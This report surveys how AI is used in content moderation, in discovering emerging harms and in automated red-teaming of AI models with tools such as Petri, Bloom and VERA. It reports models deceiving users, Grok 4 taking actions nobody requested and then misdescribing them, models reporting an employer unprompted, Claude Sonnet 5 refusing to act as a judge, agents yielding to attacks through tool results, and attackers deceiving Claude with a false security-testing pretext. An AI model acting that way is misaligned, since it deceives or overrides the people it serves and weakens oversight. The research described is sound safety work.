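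A count of incidents also cannot show that AI caused them or that each decision was wrong, but it can supply cases for a closer look. In the spring of 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram accounts of two German creators with about 390,000 and over 820,000 followers, according to taz's *Zensur auf Meta-Plattformen*. Both appealed, and Meta told them it would not restore their accounts, but it later did so after further appeals and public pressure. Repro Uncensored's director suspects that the German word for "clitoris" triggered the suspensions. She accepts that software can ban people by accident, but sees intent when a company upholds the ban on appeal.

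Automated review could also explain this. taz reports that Meta says it checks appeals automatically. If the software that checks an appeal misses the same things as the first system, it will uphold the ban without anyone at Meta intending it. Meta says elsewhere that people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts, so perhaps software handles an earlier stage. Repro Uncensored's data includes 296 incidents with a reported appeal. Only 98 of them had a documented reply, and it isn't known whether a person wrote any of those replies.

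Outside bodies that review individual moderation decisions struggle to get the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe, which settles disputes between users and platforms out of court, ruled against the platforms in more than three-quarters of its early decisions, according to Tech Buzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. But that figure includes cases the centre decided for the user by default because the platform didn't send the content. The centre's later *Transparency Report* (2026) says platforms fail to provide the content in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts. Without it, nobody outside the company can tell whether the suspension was correct.

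Users' complaints about removals also can't show which violations a model misses. Harrison Dupré mentions earlier reporting by her outlet, Futurism, that Meta left up AI-generated videos of child abuse even after users had reported them. Any measure of how well AI moderates has to include these failures.

### The Oversight Board on disabled accounts

A wrongly removed post and a wrongly closed account each count as one mistake, but someone who loses an account can lose their business, their contacts and years of photographs. In June 2026 the Oversight Board ruled on a permanent ban for the first time, in a case Meta had referred to it. The Instagram user had more than 70,000 followers and had posted two images of a journalist with a bullseye over her face.

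The board agreed with the ban and mainly criticized Meta for responding too slowly to the threats. The journalist had to complain through Meta employees she knew. After her first complaint, Meta removed a post that insulted her but left the threats up. Staff identified the threats and disabled the account only after her second complaint. This is a single case, but it shows that escalation to people inside the company doesn't guarantee a correct decision. The board thought the lack of specific guidance might explain why Meta had missed the threats, and warned that vague criteria could lead reviewers to decide the same facts differently.

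More than 750 people submitted comments that met the board's terms. Many said that Meta had banned them for child sexual exploitation content they had never posted. Many also said that the decisions seemed automatic, even on appeal. The board didn't establish how many of these complaints were justified.

Keeping the number of wrongful bans small would take a very low error rate. Board member McConnell writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many of them for good reason. If Meta disabled two billion and only one in 10,000 of those bans was wrong, it would close 200,000 accounts by mistake each year.

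The board also criticised the choice of penalties. Instagram doesn't temporarily suspend accounts for breaking its rules. It can stop them from broadcasting live, which it did to this user ten times, and then ban them permanently, so a small error in a model's judgement can have a very large effect. The board asked companies to tell users what part automation played in a decision and to prioritise human review in borderline cases. Because this was a pilot, the board made no formal recommendations to Meta.

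### A test that would settle it

Benchmarks that rank AI systems against each other, such as the one by Waibl and colleagues, can't show whether any of them does better than a trained moderator. A fair comparison would work roughly like this:

1. An outside body draws posts at random from each language and each type of rule. It includes posts that software didn't flag, with extra weight on those that scored just below the threshold, since violations are rare among the rest.
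2. Ordinary moderators judge the posts in their usual working conditions. The model judges the same posts with the same information, such as the thread and the account's history.
3. A second group of moderators judges them with the model's suggestion on the screen, because assisted review may do better than either alone.
4. Three experts who are fluent in the language, and whose decisions didn't train the model, judge each post separately without seeing anyone else's answer.
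5. The outside body publishes precision and recall for each group and language, the most harmful mistakes, and how often the experts disagreed.
6. Meta repeats the test whenever it changes the model.

The test would need several thousand posts in each language to distinguish an error rate of 10% from one of 8.7%. If each moderator's decision took one minute and each expert's took three, reviewing 5,000 posts would take about 920 hours per language. Ten people working six hours a day could finish one language in just over three weeks.

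If the model had higher precision and recall than both groups of moderators in a language, accuracy would no longer be a good reason to have people make routine decisions in that language. If it found more violations but also removed more harmless posts, Meta would have to decide whether missing a violation was worse than removing a harmless post, and the answer might be different for death threats than for nudity. The model could also be more accurate than the moderators in English but less accurate in Amharic. Meta could then automate moderation in English and keep its Amharic reviewers.

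## How AI finds risks that no rule names yet

A comparison like the one above needs a written rule, because experts can't label a post as a violation until they agree on what it violates. But some harms appear before anyone has written a rule against them. Companies and researchers now use AI to look for these harms in conversations, public complaints, published research and groups of accounts. Someone already knew about most of what they have reported so far, although it was missing from a particular list or classifier.

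### Why a trained classifier misses new harms

A classifier trained on 10,000 scam messages and 10,000 ordinary ones gives high scores to messages that resemble the scams. A new kind of abuse may resemble neither group, so its score depends on accidental similarities and will often be low. Reviewers then never see or label it, so the next version has no examples of it either.

Giving a language model a written policy doesn't solve this. In the earlier example, the forum's policy covers only threats, so a model applying it would probably allow a post offering forged prescriptions.

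Other harms are visible only across many interactions. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user could be testing the site or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A classifier that scores one request at a time can't distinguish the two. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, consider having people read the unflagged conversations for such patterns impractical at their scale and a possible threat to privacy.

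### Grouping similar conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns without a list of harms to start from. It works roughly like this:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as what task the user wanted done. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is close to the lists for answers with similar meanings.
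3. An algorithm called k-means sorts the answers into groups. It picks a number of centres, assigns each answer to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats.
4. A larger model reads a sample from each group, along with some answers from other groups for contrast, and writes a title and a short summary.
5. In research use, software drops groups with too few users or conversations, and another model removes summaries that contain private information.
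6. Analysts explore the groups on a map, which they can colour by growth or by how often existing classifiers flag the conversations.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Human reviewers would cost about $33,000, using the earlier assumption of a minute per item and $20 an hour.

Anthropic ran Clio after releasing the tool that lets Claude operate a computer, and before the 2024 US elections. For the elections, staff looked through the groups of conversations Clio produced, ran Clio again on suspicious groups and read some conversations. Most of the activity they removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which Anthropic's policy already prohibited.

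Clio also helped find errors in existing classifiers. A model scored conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average score for each group of conversations with the classifiers' flags. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they differed, the classifiers had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and had wrongly flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Finding these errors is useful, but they show software enforcing a known rule badly rather than Anthropic discovering a new harm.

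In their main accuracy test of Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio's groups matched the right topics 94% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can describe common topics, but it doesn't settle whether Clio can help find risks that no rule names yet, because none of the topics was a harm that analysts had to notice for themselves. Tamkin and colleagues also say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse.

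Sumers and colleagues' system is better suited to studying one user closely. A model summarises each interaction, then reads hundreds of the summaries together and reports on the user's overall activity, citing interactions that a person can check. Reviewers judged 96% of the summaries of individual interactions accurate enough to assess harm. The model receives a list of harms and an instruction to flag obviously harmful behaviour that isn't on it. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't cover. Apart from the work of known testers, however, the worst misuse Anthropic had seen was a small amount of advertising spam.

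### When the groups exaggerate

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, design their own studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that each group analysed about 250,000 conversations without seeing the text. When a study found misuse, Anthropic passed the combined results to its safeguards team.

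The pilot also showed that the system can easily report problems that don't exist. If a researcher asks Claude what it did wrong in each conversation, it will find something, even when it behaved well. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists several exaggerated labels, such as "uncritical sycophancy" for agreeing with the user. The instructions for naming groups also slightly favour titles that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic removed one set of results from the Oxford study because it strongly suspected that a badly worded question had produced misleading groups.

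About 10% of conversations on Claude's website cover several topics, but each conversation goes into only one group. Two runs on the same data also produce different groups. Anthropic therefore advises researchers to include an option such as "nothing notable" and to use a separate classifier to measure how common a harm is. An alarming new group is a reason to read some of its conversations, but outside researchers aren't allowed to read them.

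### Whether the summaries protect privacy

The privacy protections depend on the purpose. For safety work, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the model that removes private details. A small number of authorised staff can also trace results back to accounts, which they need to do to ban anyone. The public dispute is about the research version, whose results Anthropic shares.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio, not the live system. They added artificial medical conversations to 1,000 real ones from the public WildChat dataset. The attacker knew a target's age, gender and one symptom, and could plant conversations to try to learn the target's illness from the published summaries. When Clio ran on Claude models, the strongest attack identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing without the summaries.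 It reached 81% with another family of models.

In a more cautious attack, the attacker guessed only when a summary seemed to reveal the illness. With Claude models, the attacker guessed for 17 of the 100 targets and was right every time. Among 100,000 conversations, the attack succeeded for only 2 of 100 targets, and the attacker had to know five symptoms. These tests left out Clio's final privacy check, but Annamalai and colleagues tested such checks separately and found that they missed major leaks.

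Anthropic acknowledged the risk and said it was exploring better filtering and tighter access. It later gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to attack the results of the outside studies. The researchers couldn't identify any user, though they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per group. It considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because the attacker wouldn't know when to plant them, and they would have to be selected in random sampling and then pass both automated and human review.

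Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn the details of a study in advance. They also argue that an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

Random sampling is probably Anthropic's best defence, because an attack works only if the sample includes the target's conversation as well as the attacker's. If Anthropic drew 250,000 conversations from 100 million (an assumed total), each conversation would have a 1 in 400 chance of being chosen. An attempt to leak a particular conversation would therefore usually fail, however many others the attacker planted.

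*Urania* (2025) proposes a similar system with a formal guarantee called differential privacy. Adding or removing one conversation may change the probability of any result only slightly:

probability with the conversation ≤ e^ε × probability without it + δ

Here δ is a very small allowance for failure, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. If ε is 0.1, one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 11%, ignoring δ. Five conversations together can change it by at most about 65%. A harm that appears in only five conversations would therefore be hard to notice in the results, so a strong guarantee of this kind conflicts with the search for rare new harms.

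### Reading public complaints

People often complain in public about harms that a company's own records don't show. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a paper mostly by Google researchers, used a language model to build a list of AI harms from posts on Reddit, a site made up of thousands of discussion forums:

1. They chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026.
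2. They collected 5.7 million posts from those forums, dating from January 2025 to June 2026. The model picked out 575,000 about AI harms.
3. The model recorded details such as who was affected, and summarised each post.
4. It extracted 1.6 million short descriptions of problems, such as "API token leaks", and merged them into about 43,000.
5. It arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories and 47 subcategories, without seeing any existing list of harms.
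6. It assigned each post to one or more categories.

To check the selection in step 2, two researchers reviewed 50 posts that the model had selected and 50 that it had rejected. The published precision of 70% and recall of 97% imply that 35 of the selected posts and one of the rejected posts were about AI harms. But the model rejected roughly nine times as many posts as it selected. If one in 50 of all the rejected posts was about AI harms, the model missed about 100,000 relevant posts and its recall was nearer 80%, though one missed post is too few for a reliable estimate. At the measured precision, about 170,000 of the 575,000 selected posts weren't about AI harms.

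Later steps did better. The summaries were factually correct for 93% of the posts checked, and 89% of the category labels were correct, though the two researchers agreed with each other on only 72% of posts.

Rowe and colleagues then compared their categories with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks from published work into 24 types. Their list fully covered 13, partly covered 8 and left out 3, including the concentration of power. It also contained harms that the MIT list lacked:

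- unfair or unpredictable pay set by algorithms for gig workers, such as delivery drivers
- the use of customers' data to train models without real consent, sometimes because opt-out settings had reset
- extra work for employees whose managers adopt AI before it is ready
- grief when a company changes or withdraws an AI companion

About 8,500 posts described this grief. Their number rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model with GPT-5, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Rowe and colleagues say that the effects were visible in their data within days. But they built the categories afterward, from all 18 months of posts, so this doesn't show that anyone using the system in August 2025 would have spotted the new harm. OpenAI noticed the reaction without the system and briefly brought GPT-4o back after users protested.

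Keeping only the 20,000 most common descriptions is a serious weakness for early warning, because a new harm is usually rare at first. Choosing forums by their posts in mid-2026 could also exclude one where people had discussed a problem a year earlier and then stopped.

Many people never post about what happens to them. A job applicant may not know that software rejected her, and a man may never see a fake nude image of himself. Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated. The study also left out comments and posts under 50 words, and didn't systematically test the model in languages other than English. The size of a category can also be misleading, since the largest, user frustration, covered 45% of posts, and many of those were routine complaints about products.

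### Drawing up risks before launch

A company can also look for risks before anyone uses a product. Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues (2026), in *LITMUS*, an IBM paper, describe a tool that compares a planned use of AI with published evidence. Its input is a description of the use and one risk from the MIT list, and it works in four steps:

1. A language model combines them into a claim, such as "unfair discrimination is a risk in a car's voice controls".
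2. It splits the claim into smaller ones about particular parts of the system.
3. Software searches the web, and a model judges whether each passage it finds supports or contradicts each smaller claim.
4. The tool estimates the probability that each smaller claim is true. If it judges more than half of them supported, it lists the risk, with links to the evidence.

Tirupathi and colleagues tested the tool on 200 real incidents, rewritten as plans for systems that nobody had used yet, and on 120 invented pairs in which the risk didn't apply. They worded each claim both ways, "is a risk" and "is not a risk", and compared the tool with gpt-oss-120b, a general model without the search:

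| System and wording | Real risks found, of 200 | False risks reported, of 120 |
|---|---:|---:|
| LITMUS, "is a risk" | 196 | 33 |
| LITMUS, "is not a risk" | 177 | 11 |
| gpt-oss-120b, "is a risk" | 199 | 32 |
| gpt-oss-120b, "is not a risk" | 200 | 55 |

The paper's main score is F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

LITMUS scores 0.91 with both wordings, but its answers change substantially. With the negative wording, it misses 19 more real risks and reports 22 fewer false ones. Tirupathi and colleagues take the equal scores as a sign of consistency, even though the scores don't reflect these changes. A program that listed every risk for every product would score 0.77 on this test.

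The clearest advantage of LITMUS is its evidence. It links to pages that its search found, including ones that argue against the risk. When researchers checked 75 citations from the general model, only a third gave the paper's correct title.

If a risk is undocumented and the search finds nothing useful, LITMUS gives the same verdict as when the evidence contradicts the claim. Tirupathi and colleagues acknowledge that it will therefore tend to reject new hazards, such as the little-studied risks from several AI agents interacting. A separate verdict of "no evidence found" would help, and the method LITMUS builds on already allows one for the smaller claims.

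LITMUS can reach the wrong conclusion even when it finds plenty of evidence. One test case was based on Zillow, a property company that closed its home-buying business after inaccurate price predictions. LITMUS found research describing accurate house-price models and concluded that the risk didn't apply.

Meta planned to automate this kind of review on a much larger scale. According to internal documents described in the 2025 WBHM article mentioned earlier, AI would take over up to 90% of the company's reviews of privacy and social risks in new products. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision. Meta said that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complex issues. For that to work, someone has to recognise that an issue is new, which is hard to do from answers to questions written about older products.

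### Linking accounts that look harmless alone

Grouping conversations has the best record at catching coordinated misuse. Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own. Staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together to abuse the service, and banned them. In another case, many accounts used the same complicated prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Clio also flagged unusual traffic from several accounts, which turned out to be reselling access to Claude.

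Some of these accounts used formats that an exact text match would have missed, but Clio could group them because it compares the meaning of conversations as well as their wording. But similar conversations don't prove that accounts are coordinated. A teacher may give thirty students the same assignment, and the project that the Imperial researchers identified had left its own phrases in the conversations of many unrelated users. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic doesn't ban accounts automatically based on these groups alone, and that authorised staff read the conversations first.

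The espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 required more investigation. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They told Claude that they worked for a cybersecurity firm and were testing defences, according to Paul, Weiss' *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*. Real security firms make similar requests, so a single conversation might not have revealed the attack.

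Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company detected suspicious activity, which a later investigation found to be an espionage campaign. Anthropic credits the work to its threat intelligence team, which investigates real cases of misuse. The company banned the accounts, notified the affected organisations and shared its findings with government agencies. It also added new classifiers, according to The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack*, so software can now look for some of the patterns that people had to identify in this case.

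### New risks or new names

"New" can mean new to a company's list or new to everyone, and the evidence so far is mostly of the former:

| Finding | Where it was missing | Who already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Buying ingredients for explosives with Claude's help | The monitor's list of harms | Anyone who works on preventing bombings |
| Explicit text in translation | The classifiers' flags | Anthropic, whose policy banned it |
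| Grief over AI companions | The MIT list | The users, OpenAI and some researchers |
| Unfair pay set by algorithms | The MIT list | The workers |

Finding these gaps is still worthwhile because a company can't act on a harm that only its users know about. Once staff have named the harm, they can write a rule or test models for it. But the claim that AI finds emerging risks sooner than people do needs a different kind of evidence.

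One way to get it would be to hide a known harm and time its rediscovery:

1. Choose a harm with a known starting date, such as the grief over GPT-4o in August 2025.
2. Give the system only data from before that date, and use a model whose training ended earlier too. Otherwise it may have read about the harm already.
3. Add the later data one week at a time. Analysts who don't know which harm to look for investigate a fixed number of groups each week.
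4. Record when they identify the harm and how many false leads they follow first.
5. Give other analysts the same number of hours to read random posts, and compare the dates.
6. Repeat the test with rarer harms, and with periods in which nothing new happened.

The comparison in step 5 could show that the software has little advantage over a human reader. Posts about companion grief were about 1.5% of those that Rowe and colleagues selected, so a person who read 100 of the selected posts at random would have a 78% chance of seeing at least one. The model would still have helped by finding the 575,000 posts, but a few hours of reading might have revealed the harm without the later steps.

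Software should do better with rare harms spread over many accounts, but the sample size and minimum group size limit how rare a harm it can detect. In a sample of 250,000 conversations with a minimum group size of 50, a harm must appear in at least one conversation in 5,000 to form its own group, even if the grouping is perfect. A harm in one conversation per 100,000 would appear only two or three times. Anthropic could measure the limit in practice by adding artificial conversations about an invented harm to a test dataset and increasing their number until analysts noticed. An equivalent test for LITMUS would restrict its search to documents published before an incident and check whether LITMUS still lists the risk.

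These tests would work only for harms that leave a trace in the data. Clio can't show what people do after a conversation ends, or follow a scheme that uses one company's model for one part and a rival's for another. Its published studies also leave out business customers. To find harms that Clio misses, companies would need outside reports, such as from banks that see the resulting fraud or doctors who treat the people harmed.

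## How AI models are used to test other models

Outside reports usually arrive after someone has been harmed, so developers also try to provoke harmful behaviour before release by putting a model in invented situations and recording what it does. People used to write most of these tests and read the results. Models now do much of this work, so a small team can run thousands of tests in a few days. The value of the tests depends on how closely they resemble real use and whether the scoring software detects failures.

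Perez and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, described the basic method in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). One model wrote questions, a chatbot answered them, and a classifier scored the answers for offensive content. This uncovered tens of thousands of offensive replies. Current testing systems hold longer conversations with the model under test and give it tools, because behaviour such as lying about finished work may take many steps to appear.

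### From a concern to a scored transcript

Most of these tools divide the work between an *auditor*, which runs the test, a *target*, which is the model under test, and a *judge*, which scores the transcript. The procedure is roughly this:

1. A researcher names a concern and describes a situation in a few sentences, called a seed instruction.
2. The auditor writes the target's instructions, plays the user and invents the results of any tools the target calls.
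3. The auditor adapts to the target's answers. In some tools it can also rewind the conversation and try another approach.
4. The judge scores the transcript, for example from 1 to 10 for deceiving the user.
5. People read the transcripts with the worst scores, decide whether the failures are real and revise the seed instructions.

Suppose a developer worries that its model claims to have done work that it skipped. The seed instruction might describe an office with 40 invoices to check. The auditor plays the office manager and makes up each invoice when the target asks for it, but returns an error message when the target tries to open invoice 23. If the target reports that all 40 are in order, the judge should give it a high score for deception. A person then checks that the error message appeared in the transcript, since the auditor may have failed to send it.

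### Petri and Bloom

Petri is a free tool for finding problems that researchers haven't measured yet. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes the tool's first large trial, which tested 14 target models with 111 seed instructions. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, producing 555 transcripts and 2,775 scores for each target. The trial produced 7,770 transcripts in total, many of them tens of thousands of tokens long. A person who spent an hour on each transcript and read six a day would need about 1,300 working days to read them all.

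Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates that Anthropic found concerning. In a separate experiment, models sometimes tried to report an employer for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the company's documents said this was harmless. Anthropic suspects the models were partly following the conventions of stories about corporate wrongdoing.

Anthropic reports average scores instead of a total number of failures, and warns that these averages are rarely useful in absolute terms. Many of the seed instructions don't try to provoke the behaviour being scored, so adding more that do would raise every model's score. Comparing models on the same set of instructions is more informative.

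Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) expanded the set of seed instructions to 181. With two auditors and three judges, each target had 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then describing them inaccurately when asked.

In May 2026, when Petri 3.0 came out, Anthropic handed the tool to Meridian Labs, a non-profit that develops AI tests (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Anthropic wanted outsiders to see Petri's results as neutral. It has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute relies heavily on the tool to test whether models would sabotage AI research. The handover makes the software more independent, but users still often choose auditor and judge models made by the companies whose models they are testing.

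Petri 3.0 also includes Bloom, a tool for measuring how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages, in which a model expands the researcher's description of the behaviour, writes scenarios to provoke it, plays them out with the target and judges the results. The tool then reports the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10.

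Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models for four behaviours, including encouraging a user's delusions and resisting shutdown. They ran 300 conversations with each model for each behaviour, or 19,200 in total, and needed only a few days to design and generate the tests.

To check whether Bloom detects real differences in behaviour, its developers secretly instructed models to show ten quirks, such as flattery, and compared them with the same models without the instructions. Bloom distinguished the two versions for every quirk except self-promotion, which the ordinary model showed about as often as the altered one. This is good evidence that Bloom can detect behaviour that a model has been told to show, but a tendency learned in training may be subtler.

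The choice of auditor also mattered. One model was altered to become more cheerful as a conversation went on. It scored about six points higher than the ordinary model when Claude Opus 4.1 was the auditor, but about one point higher when GPT-5 was. A low score can therefore mean that the target behaves well or that the auditor didn't bring out the behaviour.

### VERA, from published risks to checked evidence

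Petri and Bloom rely on a judge's reading of a conversation in which the auditor has simulated the tools. VERA lets agents act on working email, payment and other services in a sandbox, an isolated set of computers, and then checks what changed. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Testing LLM Agents at Scale*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads about 800 papers and sorts what it finds into 124 risks, 77 methods of attack and 30 kinds of setting, such as email or banking.
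2. Another model combines one item from each list into a specific harm that could occur. After removing duplicates and combinations that make no sense, Feng and colleagues had 39,078 possible goals, from which they built 1,600 test cases.
3. For each case, a model writes the starting conditions and a short program that checks whether the harm occurred.
4. An attacking model spends up to ten turns trying to make the agent cause the harm.
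5. If the attacking model claims success, the program checks the evidence. It looks first at the state of the services, such as whether money has moved, then at the record of the agent's actions, and relies on the agent's own words only when nothing else applies.

The last step guards against an agent that claims to have refused after making the payment, or claims to have made a payment that never went through. Feng and colleagues ran the cases on four agent products, using several underlying models. They also removed the attack from each case to see whether the agent could do the ordinary task:

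| Product | Ordinary tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded through user messages | Attacks that succeeded through messages and tool results |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Code | 80.1% | 95.2% | 93.1% |
| Hermes | 74.8% | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Codex | 69.1% | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| OpenClaw | 58.0% | 82.8% | 89.1% |
| Average | 70.5% | 90.6% | 93.9% |

These failure rates are very high, but they describe agents facing a persistent attacker, not ordinary users. The ranking may also mislead, because a run that crashes counts as a failed attack, so an unreliable product can look safer than it is. OpenClaw had the lowest attack success rates, but Feng and colleagues say it also crashed more often.

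The researchers attribute the 20-point gap between ordinary tasks and attacks through user messages to the attacking model's ability to adapt. Some of the gap may instead come from how the two are scored, since an ordinary task passes only if the agent gets several things right, while an attack succeeds if the agent takes a single harmful action.

The checking programs can catch a false report of success but not a false report of failure, because VERA records no harm whenever the attacking model reports that it failed. Feng and colleagues don't compare the programs' verdicts with human judgement. A program that checks the wrong account will give the same wrong answer every time, so a person should inspect at least a sample of the 1,600.

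Agents also need to be tested as complete products because their failures can come from how their parts interact. In *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), Ghosh, Simkin and colleagues used AI attackers and evaluators, with human oversight, to test a research assistant made by the chip company NVIDIA. They published records of 10,796 runs, with and without defences, so other researchers can check how a problem in one component spread to the next.

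### What a million clean tests would prove

Suppose a model passes all n tests. Its true failure rate could still be above zero. If the rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table shows what the bound allows at several sizes of test:

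| Tests with no failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---:|---:|
| 300, as for one model and behaviour in Bloom | 1% | 10 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 million |
| 1,600, the number of cases in VERA | 0.19% | 1.9 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3,000 |

Ruling out rare failures takes a very large number of tests, which is a strong argument for automating the testing. A single failure in n tests raises the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate from about 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

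Running the tests may be affordable, but reviewing the results could take a lot of human time. The median VERA run used 155,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. At assumed prices of $1 and $5 per million tokens, that is about 17 cents per run, or $170,000 for a million runs. If the judge wrongly flagged one in 1,000 harmless transcripts, a million runs would produce about 1,000 false alarms. At an hour each, one person would need 167 working days to read them. If the true failure rate were one in a million, reviewers would find about one real failure among all the flagged transcripts.

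The bound also weakens when the judge misses failures. If the judge catches a share r of them, the bound after n clean tests is 3 ÷ (n × r). At 90% recall, the bound after a million clean tests is about 3,300 failures per billion uses instead of 3,000. If the judge always misses a certain kind of failure, the tests give no bound on that kind.

The tests must also be independent. Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times and found that the scenarios with very high or very low average scores gave similar results each time. A developer could therefore learn little more from a million tests, made from 1,000 variations of each of 1,000 scenarios, than from 1,000 tests.

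Most importantly, the tests have to resemble real use. Suppose one use in 1,000 is a long bookkeeping task and the model falsifies a figure in 1% of those tasks, but the tests include none of them. Running more of the same tests wouldn't reveal the problem, yet a billion uses would produce 10,000 falsified reports, more than three times the upper limit of 3,000 estimated from a million tests without a failure.

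Tests that are deliberately harder than ordinary use can be reassuring if the model passes them. But there is no general formula for converting a failure rate under attack into one for ordinary users. To estimate the failure rate in ordinary use, a developer would need test cases drawn in proportion to what people ask the model to do, and would also have to monitor the model after release for unexpected uses.

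### Errors and favouritism in judging models

*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research that found strong language models agreed with people more than 80% of the time when rating open-ended chats. It also cites evidence that these models' scores can depend on an answer's position, its length and the order of the scoring criteria. A long, polished answer may therefore score better than a short one that says the same thing.

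Judges may also favour models from their own company. In Petri's first trial, GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did, but mostly agreed with them about other companies' models. Anthropic calls the evidence for such favouritism slight. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, tended to give scores of either 1 or 10, so Anthropic advises against using it as the only judge.

Evidence that Bloom's scores match people's is limited. Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with Claude Opus 4.1's, where 1 would mean that both put the transcripts in the same order. With so few transcripts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.75 to 0.92. The researchers had also refined the judge's instructions by studying the mistakes of Claude models, which may have helped Opus.

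A judge's scores can have a high rank correlation with human scores and still be wrong. A judge that added two points to every human score would have a perfect rank correlation but would raise every 5 and 6 to at least 7, Bloom's threshold. Gupta and colleagues therefore also checked agreement on low, medium and high scores separately, and found that Opus agreed with people most on the low and high ones.

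A larger check had worse results. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers predicted that their judge would have at least 90% accuracy and a kappa of at least 0.8 against human labels. The judge had 88% accuracy but a kappa of 0.517. Its precision was about 60% on two sets of adversarial prompts.

Some studies use several AI judges. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan et al., 2026) averages the scores of one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) uses three judges from companies whose models aren't otherwise in the experiment. The researchers first tried Claude Sonnet 5, but it often refused to judge. If a judge refuses mainly the worst transcripts, leaving them out makes the target model look safer.

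A panel reduces the effect of any one judge's favouritism, but not the errors that the judges share. Other remedies change how a judge scores. Petri's judge must copy out the relevant passages before it writes a summary, which reduced invented details and lets a person check the evidence quickly. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts themselves and found that a judge's scores were closer to their labels when it scored one behaviour at a time rather than all at once.

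### Auditors that repeat familiar scenarios

An AI auditor can run thousands of conversations, but they may all be much alike. Early versions of Petri's auditor asked leading questions, and either gave up too soon or pressed the target model until it complied. Its messages also had a recognisable style, using the word "curious" 233 times as often as messages in a large set of human chats and asking almost six times as many questions.

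Anthropic found that models were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch but good at producing variations on a person's idea. So it had people supply more ideas, and Petri 2.0 added 70 new seed instructions, covering situations such as several AI systems colluding. Changing the auditor also helps, although *Audit tools of the trade* warns that what an auditor elicits "can be sensitive to the context" it receives. Researchers should therefore publish the auditor's instructions along with the results.

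VERA varies its tests by combining risks, attacks and settings instead of asking a model to think of something new. It adds a category to its lists only if at least five papers or attack scenarios support it, so it will be late to include new risks.

In the same paper, Feng and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3Guard, the safety classifier, on data from VERA. Its accuracy rose from 67% to 93% on VERA's cases, but only from 59.4% to 61.7% on R-Judge, a separate test of agent safety, although recall on R-Judge more than doubled. A developer that trains and tests on similar scenarios could easily overestimate how much safer its product has become.

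### Models that recognise a test

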